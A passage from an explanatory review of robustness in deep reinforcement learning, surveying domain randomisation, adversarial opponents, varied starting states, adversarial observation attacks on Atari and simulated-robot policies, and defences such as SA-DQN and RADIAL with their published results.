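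| Varied robots, worst 10% of runs | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 | 3,396 |
| Varied robots, worst 5% of runs | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 | 3,083 |

According to the paper, a return above 2,500 roughly means the hopper moves forward for the whole episode without falling. By this measure, the policy trained on one robot fell in more than half of the tests. Training on all runs from varied robots reduced the share of falls to between a quarter and a half, and training on the worst 10% of those runs reduced it to between 5% and 10%.

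Varying the robot during training nearly doubled the mean return. Concentrating on the worst runs then more than doubled the 10th-percentile return but lowered the mean by 5%. Narrowing the focus further, to only the worst 5% of runs, reduced both figures.

These results concern properties that had varied in training. The researchers also trained a policy with the torso mass fixed at 6, varying only the other three properties, and tested it with different masses. It coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had also varied in training. Robustness to changes in some dynamics properties therefore carried over partly to changes in another.

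Domain randomisation also requires a reasonable guess at the range of conditions the robot will face. In another experiment, the target hopper was far outside the likely range. The researchers used data from the target to shift the range towards it and had a good policy after 11 episodes on the target. They estimate that training from scratch on the target with TRPO would have taken more than 20,000 episodes. The target was itself a simulation, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work on a physical robot.

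### A trained opponent

No one can list every way a simulator might differ from the real world. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tried to represent all such differences as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force at the points of contact that opposes the motion. They reasoned that a robot able to withstand well-chosen forces should also cope with changed friction or mass.

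A second neural network, the opponent, learns to apply the forces. It observes the same state as the robot's policy and receives the negative of its reward. It can push only at certain points, such as the hopper's foot, both feet of a two-legged walker, or the middle of a pendulum balanced on a cart. The two networks take turns learning, with one held fixed while the other trains. The force has to be limited, because an opponent that is too strong can always stop the robot from completing its task.

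The opponent's pushes were well timed. When the cart was moving fast with the pendulum upright, the opponent pushed the pendulum in the direction of travel. The cart had to speed up to stay underneath it, and could run out of room. A push the other way would have done less harm, since the cart could have recovered by slowing down.

For each robot, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with an opponent and 50 without. The table gives the average return of the best policy from each group when nothing disturbed it.

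| Robot | Trained without opponent | Trained with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The two-route example suggests that a robust policy should score lower in undisturbed conditions, but here training with an opponent lowered scores by at most about 1%, and it raised them by 7% to 8% for two robots. These results don't contradict the example, which compares the best possible policies. If training with an opponent raises the undisturbed score, ordinary training must have failed to find the best policy. The pushes may have helped by taking the robot into states that it would otherwise have explored too little.

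To test robustness, the researchers first trained a new opponent against each finished policy. The policies that had trained with an opponent did better, unsurprisingly, because they had practised against the same kind of pushes. The more informative test changed the robot's mass and friction, which had stayed fixed in training. Policies trained with an opponent earned higher returns across most combinations of mass and friction for the hopper and half-cheetah, so practice with forces had carried over to changed physical properties, as the researchers expected.

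The paper shows these results as graphs and does not state how strong the forces were. It also does not include a comparison with random forces of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from choosing the forces well rather than from applying any force at all.

### Random or chosen disturbances in training

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, compared three ways of training policies for four simulated robots: without disturbances, with random disturbances, and with adversarially chosen ones. Some disturbances shifted the robot's state directly, for example by changing a joint's angle or speed. Others varied the robot's physical properties during the episode, between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values.

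The researchers chose disturbances by computing which small change would make the policy take a larger action, because large actions can make a robot unstable. The method never calculates which change would most reduce the reward, so these disturbances are not true worst cases. During training, the researchers gradually disturbed more steps, up to 10% for shifted states and 50% for changed properties.

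In the pendulum task, policies trained with either kind of shifted state were more robust than the one trained without disturbance. But neither kind was always better:

- When the test used chosen shifts, training with chosen shifts worked best at the frequencies seen in training. At higher frequencies, training with random shifts held up better.
- When the test used random shifts, the policy trained with chosen shifts remained stable at every frequency, while the one trained with random shifts got worse as they became more common.

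Carry-over was therefore better from chosen shifts to random ones than the other way round, at least within the trained range.

The difference between random and chosen changes was smaller when the researchers altered mass and friction. Both kinds of training produced policies that coped much better than policies trained without disturbances. Policies trained with chosen changes tended to get higher rewards, but Mandlekar and colleagues say it isn't clear that choosing the changes brought a substantial benefit. This is a reason to try simple randomisation first.

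They also tested whether robust policies are robust because they use less effort, since a robot that already uses nearly all its strength to stay upright has little left for an unexpected push. On the undisturbed pendulum, the average squared force fell from 1.41 with ordinary training to 0.03 with random changes and 0.015 with chosen ones. The walker's effort also fell, from 15.2 to 9.2 and 8.7. But the hopper's effort rose from 2.2 to 2.6 and 4.6, so saving effort cannot be the whole explanation.

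All these comparisons are less certain because the researchers trained 15 agents of each type and reported only the one with the best learning curve. They did this because their method also tended to produce poor agents. The results therefore show what training with disturbances can achieve when it goes well, and someone who trains a single policy this way might get a much worse one.

### Starting in more places

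Policies can do well on the standard simulated tasks without learning to recover from disturbances. An episode begins with the walker upright and close to its normal gait, and ends when it falls. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues found that policies trained this way performed well only in the narrow range of states they had visited. Small pushes made the walker fall, and it could not get up. A swimmer turned to face another way could not turn back.

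These policies were very simple. One kind calculated the motor forces as a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings, and the other first passed the readings through fixed random functions. They matched or beat published neural-network scores on several tasks. Since they were just as brittle, network size is probably not the main cause of the brittleness, and the training conditions are a more likely cause.

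The researchers then started some walkers lying on the ground and swimmers facing in random directions. They no longer ended episodes after a fall, and they adjusted the rewards to encourage standing up or turning the right way. For the test, they pushed walkers and hoppers along their direction of movement for half a second, and turned swimmers by up to 90 degrees either way. None of these disturbances had happened during a training episode.

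Rajeswaran and colleagues report that policies trained from varied starting states generalised better and could recover from large pushes. They also tested robots trained from a narrow range of starting states without the rule that ended episodes after a fall, which helps separate the effect of the starting states from that of the rule.

These policies had not been pushed in training, but they had been on the ground, and a walker that has practised getting up can recover from a fall whatever caused it. The swimmer's test was even closer to its training, because turning it partway through an episode leaves it facing the wrong way, much as it was at the start of some training episodes. Random opening actions may have helped the Amidar agents for a similar reason.

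### Tests on other kinds of disturbance

Most of these studies trained and tested policies with changes to the robot's motion. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) tested whether training against one kind of disturbance protects agents from a very different one. It used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup, and one policy controlled both cooks.

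Before play began, the researchers made up to three changes to the kitchen, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter or putting onions in a pot. The cooks could have produced all the altered kitchens themselves, so these were off-policy states in Witty and colleagues' terms, not unreachable ones. Some changes were random, and others came from a method that looks for the objects most likely to make the policy abandon its usual actions.

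The table compares four training methods, with scores averaged over six kitchen layouts. The last method, Boosted Adversarial Training, first uses supervised learning to teach the policy to act in altered kitchens roughly as it would in the normal one, then continues with reinforcement learning in both kinds of kitchen.

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
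| Ordinary, with extra training time | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Against small observation changes | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| From varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted Adversarial Training | 418 | 249 | 164 |

The ordinary policy lost 88% of its score when a few objects were misplaced, even when their positions were random. Other policies scored several times as much in the altered kitchens, so these kitchens were not much harder.

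Training against small observation changes helped only a little. It raised the average score in altered kitchens but lowered the score in the normal kitchen by a third. With random changes, it did worse than ordinary training in two of the six layouts. Training from varied kitchens was far more effective and barely lowered the score in the normal one. Wang and Liu conclude that methods designed for small observation changes don't suit this problem.

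Varied starts and Boosted Adversarial Training had an advantage, however, because both trained policies on the same kinds of change that the test used. Half of their altered training kitchens came from the method later used to choose changes for the test. Their high scores are therefore evidence that training on particular kinds of change helps a policy handle those kinds, but not that it helps with others.

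Training helped most against a new disturbance when that disturbance led to states or motions similar to those in training. Training with applied forces prepared robots for changes in mass and friction because these also affect how the robot moves, and practicing getting up prepared walkers for a push. Small changes to observations don't move any objects, so an agent trained with them gets no practice in a rearranged kitchen.

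Researchers can now test more systematically whether robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over to others. Gu and colleagues built two levels of difficulty into Robust Gymnasium. The easier level adds random noise to any part of the loop between agent and environment, and the harder one uses an adversary to choose changes to observations or actions. To measure carry-over, a researcher could train one policy against each kind of disturbance and test every policy against all of them. Testing the policies without disturbances as well would show whether training for robustness had reduced their ordinary performance.

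## Small changes to observations chosen to do harm

An adversarial observation attack changes the image or sensor readings that reach the policy, within a size limit, so that the policy picks a bad action. The attack leaves the environment itself unchanged, whereas in Wang and Liu's altered kitchens the onions had actually moved. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts these attacks among the most extensively studied on deep reinforcement learning.

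### Why a tiny change can matter

Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers. The attacker works out how changing each pixel would affect the probability the network assigns to its current choice, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each shift has almost no effect alone, but the effects add up because they all lower the same probability.

The networks that Huang and colleagues attacked received four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a network's preference for moving up over moving down were a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 0.001 in whichever direction lowers the preference would reduce it by 28,224 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.28. If the directions were random, the effects would mostly cancel, and the preference would typically shift by about 0.0017,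 168 times less. Real networks are often close enough to a weighted sum over small changes in input for the attack to work.

Huang and colleagues trained policies with DQN, TRPO and A3C on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They attacked up to three of the best policies for each combination of algorithm and game, and averaged each result over ten episodes. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the score by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most vulnerable in three of the four games.

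Concentrating the same total change in a few pixels did even more damage. In Pong, the most harmful change of this kind drew a fake ball below the real one. The attacker did not need access to the target network, because changes computed for one policy also harmed, though less severely, other policies trained on the same game, including those trained with a different algorithm.

The 0.001 result is better evidence about how these networks compute than about the danger from an altered screen. One grey level on an ordinary display is 1/255, or about 0.004, so a change of 0.001 is lost when software rounds the image to whole grey levels. An attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software after that rounding.

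### Chosen changes against random noise

Kos and Song compared random noise with changes chosen to do harm on one A3C agent playing Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect, but noise of up to 0.05 severely lowered the score. Chosen changes succeeded at sizes between 0.001 and 0.005. Chosen changes can therefore be much smaller than random noise and still work, although Kos and Song did not compare the two at the same size.

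The timing of the changes also mattered. Changing every tenth frame (125 per episode) did little harm. Changing frames only when the agent's value estimate was high (120 per episode) did far more, because the agent was then close to scoring.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* compares perturbations of equal size. The table gives average scores for ordinary PPO policies on three simulated robots. The size limit applies to each normalised sensor reading.

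| Robot | Size limit | Undisturbed | Random noise | Most harmful chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random noise lowered the hopper's score by 8% and the walker's by 3%, while the humanoid scored slightly higher with it. Changes of the same size chosen to do harm lowered all three scores by between 77% and 83%. Small random noise does little harm in Atari games too. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that an agent averaged 20.7 in Pong with random noise of 0.001 and 20.6 without it.

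A good score under random noise is therefore reassuring only if the errors the policy will encounter are random. Electronic noise in a sensor may be random, but a miscalibrated camera or a dirty lens causes the same error in every frame, and an attacker can search for errors that make the robot fail.

### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* puts the problem in the form of a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. It adds one item to an ordinary decision process, a set B(s) of false states that the adversary may show when the true state is s. For a fixed policy, the value under the worst adversary satisfies

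V(s) = min E[r(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where the minimum is over the false states ŝ in B(s), the policy draws a after seeing ŝ, and s′ follows from the true s and a. Finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's action is the false state and its reward is the agent's loss.

Finding the best policy is harder, because there may not be one. The paper shows this with three states in a ring. In each, the agent can stay or move to the next state. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary may show the agent any state at any time, and γ is 0.99. The paper's list of transitions contains misprints, but its calculated values match the version described here.

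| Policy | Worst-case value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy earns 100 from every state without an adversary but nothing with one, because it then always observes the wrong state. The random policy ignores its observations, so it earns 50 with or without the adversary.

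An optimal policy would have to match or beat every other policy from every state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, it must stay no matter what the adversary shows it. But then it also stays in state 1 and earns 0 there, which is worse than acting at random. So no stationary policy, meaning one that depends only on the current observation, is optimal.

The result depends on requiring one policy to be best from every state. With finitely many states and actions, and episodes that always begin in the same state, some stationary policy is at least as good as any other from that state, though finding it may be difficult.

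### Penalising changes of mind

The same paper shows that an adversary can reduce a policy's value by at most α times D, where D is the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities that any allowed false state can cause. At γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward. Since the return cannot exceed 100 times that reward, the bound is informative only if false observations shift the probabilities by less than about 1%. The bound supports training the policy to keep these shifts small, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will be robust.

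The method adds a smoothness penalty to the usual training objective. For each state in a batch, the program searches for the allowed false state that changes the policy's output most, then adjusts the weights to shrink that change. For DQN, the penalty applies when another action's value overtakes or comes close to that of the action originally rated highest. Suppose the network's values are 5.0 for moving up and 4.8 for moving down, and a small change to the screen changes these to 4.7 and 4.9. The penalty pushes the weights toward giving "up" the higher value on both screens.

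One version of the method computes bounds that cover every allowed false state, so it can sometimes prove that no change within the limit would alter the agent's action. At a limit of 1/255, the researchers could prove this for every action in Pong and Freeway, 98% in Bank Heist and 48% in Road Runner. Each proof covers the action on one screen and doesn't show that the action is good, since a policy that ignored its observations would pass every time.

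A simpler defence, training on attacked observations, often failed in this setting. A PPO hopper trained with attacks on half its steps scored 174 even without an attack, and one trained with attacks on every step scored 6. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such training is difficult because attacks that are too strong can make a task unsolvable, while weak ones teach little robustness.

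### Natural and attacked scores in Atari games

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a related defence called RADIAL. It computes the range of values each action could take under any allowed change to the observation and penalises overlap between the ranges. The penalty is small when two actions are nearly equal in value, since choosing the wrong one would hardly matter, and large when one is much worse.

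The table compares ordinary DQN with two defended agents, RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN, which uses the smoothness penalty. Both trained against changes of up to 1/255. Pong scores range from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21, when it wins every point.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
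| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| Bank Heist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank Heist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| Bank Heist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road Runner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
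| Road Runner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

Both defences worked against perturbations of the size used in training, and they reduced scores little or not at all in undisturbed play. Against larger perturbations, the results depended on the game.

The attack used here only tries to change the agent's action, without checking whether the new action is worse, and in Freeway it sometimes raised the score. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore added a harsher measure. At each step, they computed which actions an allowed change might produce and had the agent take the one with the lowest value by its own estimate. By this measure at 1/255, SA-DQN's score in Road Runner fell from 44,300 to 0, while RADIAL-DQN still scored 45,770. The measure can be too pessimistic because it may include actions that no allowed change would actually cause. Still, SA-DQN's high score in that game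 may be partly due to a weak attack.

RADIAL was also tested on games with many levels, some of which were held back from training. In Fruitbot, changes of 5/255 lowered a PPO agent's average score on the full range of levels from 26.1 to 8.5, but lowered RADIAL-PPO's only from 26.1 to 25.8, so the robustness carried over to new levels. In Jumper, however, RADIAL lowered the undisturbed score on training levels from 8.7 to 6.6.

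### An adversary that learns

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, replaced hand-designed attacks with a second neural network that learns by trial and error which false observations reduce the agent's reward most. This network can plan several steps ahead and doesn't need access to the agent's weights. It can alter only sensor readings, unlike the opponents that push robots.

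They then trained agents and adversaries in alternation. They also gave some agents a memory of earlier observations, so that they could detect when the latest one was implausible. In a small gridworld, an agent had an exact table of values and no neural network, yet an adversary that could report a neighbouring square as the agent's position repeatedly steered it into a trap. A policy with memory almost eliminated the problem. Some of the weakness therefore comes from relying on the current observation alone, and a smoother network would not remove it.

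Each cell below gives the undisturbed score, then the lowest average score under six types of attack. The last column shows results for the method that combines alternating training, memory and the smoothness penalty. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setting and reported the one with median robustness, which is a fairer summary than the best run.

| Robot | PPO | PPO with smoothness penalty | Combined method |
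|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

The negative scores come from robots that the adversary tricked into running backwards. Earlier attacks had merely stopped them.

The robustness reported for the smoothness penalty in 2020 held only partly against the new attack. Compared with the most harmful of the older attacks, the learned adversary lowered the scores of policies trained with the penalty by a further 5% for the hopper, 8% for the half-cheetah, 21% for the walker and 26% for the ant. These policies still did much better than ordinary PPO. However, the penalty had cut the half-cheetah's undisturbed score by about half, and the combined method recovered most of that loss.

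The ant scored −513 with memory but without alternating training. Adding alternating training raised the score to 716, and also adding the penalty raised it to 3,765. For the walker, adding the penalty to the other two parts of the combined method made almost no difference.

In robot control, RADIAL's hopper scored 3,252 under an attack that looks for the largest change in action, but this doesn't show how it would do against the stronger learned adversary. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, with the same limit on perturbation size, a hopper trained with the smoothness penalty scored 2,652 under the first type of attack and only 1,076 under the learned adversary.

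### Korkmaz's objection

All these defences limit how much each pixel or reading may change. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that the change per pixel is the wrong way to measure whether a change is small. Shifting a whole screen by one pixel looks trivial to a person, but it can turn a pixel at the edge of an object from black to white.

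Korkmaz altered Atari screens with brightness and contrast changes, blurring, compression artefacts, small rotations, shifts and changes of perspective. None of these used knowledge of the policy. Many left the screen closer to the original than adversarial changes did, on a measure of visual similarity designed to match human judgement, yet they harmed ordinary agents about as much. Shifting the Pong screen by two pixels along one axis and one along the other brought the score to −21.

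The next table compares an ordinary agent with the two defended ones. A value of 0 means the change did no harm, and 1 means the score fell to the game's minimum.

| Change | Bank Heist: ordinary | SA-DQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blurring | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
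| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The defences gave almost no protection except against blurring, which shows that robustness to tiny pixel changes does not imply general robustness. Korkmaz makes the stronger claim that defended agents are *less* robust than ordinary ones, but these results can't support it. The ordinary agents had already lost nearly everything, so the defended ones could hardly do worse.

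The evidence for the stronger claim comes from varying the size of the changes. Under brightness shifts of 3.1 to 20, the defended policy's performance collapsed while the ordinary one's barely changed. If these shifts are on the usual scale of 0 to 255, they were 3 to 20 times the size the defended policy was trained to withstand. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial changes mostly add fine detail to an image, and that training against them therefore leaves a policy more vulnerable to broader changes. This is plausible, but testing it would require training agents against each kind of change and comparing them.

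Oikarinen and colleagues had acknowledged in their own paper that their method addresses only changes within such a size limit. They warned that non-experts may read too much into words like "certified" and "robustness", and suggested extending the method to changes of brightness or rotation. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) repeats, in its account of the field, Korkmaz's finding that defended agents remain sensitive to such changes.

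### Stronger attacks since 2022

A policy's score under attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case score, since an untried attack might do more harm. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) reports that one DQN agent trained against changes of 10/255 averaged 20.1 in Pong under a quick attack of that size, but −16.7 under an attack that refined each change over 30 steps. In the same paper, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN both lost every point at 10/255, so RADIAL's perfect record at 5/255 did not extend to changes twice as large.

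*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) concludes that early defences based on smoothness were not robust enough against stronger attacks. It says alternating training was more robust but is difficult to apply to inputs as large as Atari screens. Because papers use different attacks, *RoAd-RL* (2026) proposes a common library and benchmark to make their results comparable.

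Learned adversaries also need training, and a badly tuned one makes any policy look safe. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains 2,328 attackers against each defence on each simulated robot, and reports the lowest score across three families of attack. It cites earlier evaluations that used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. Training so many attackers makes it much less likely that a defence looks good only because its attackers learned badly. It does not address Korkmaz's objection, because these kinds of attacker all search among small changes to individual readings.
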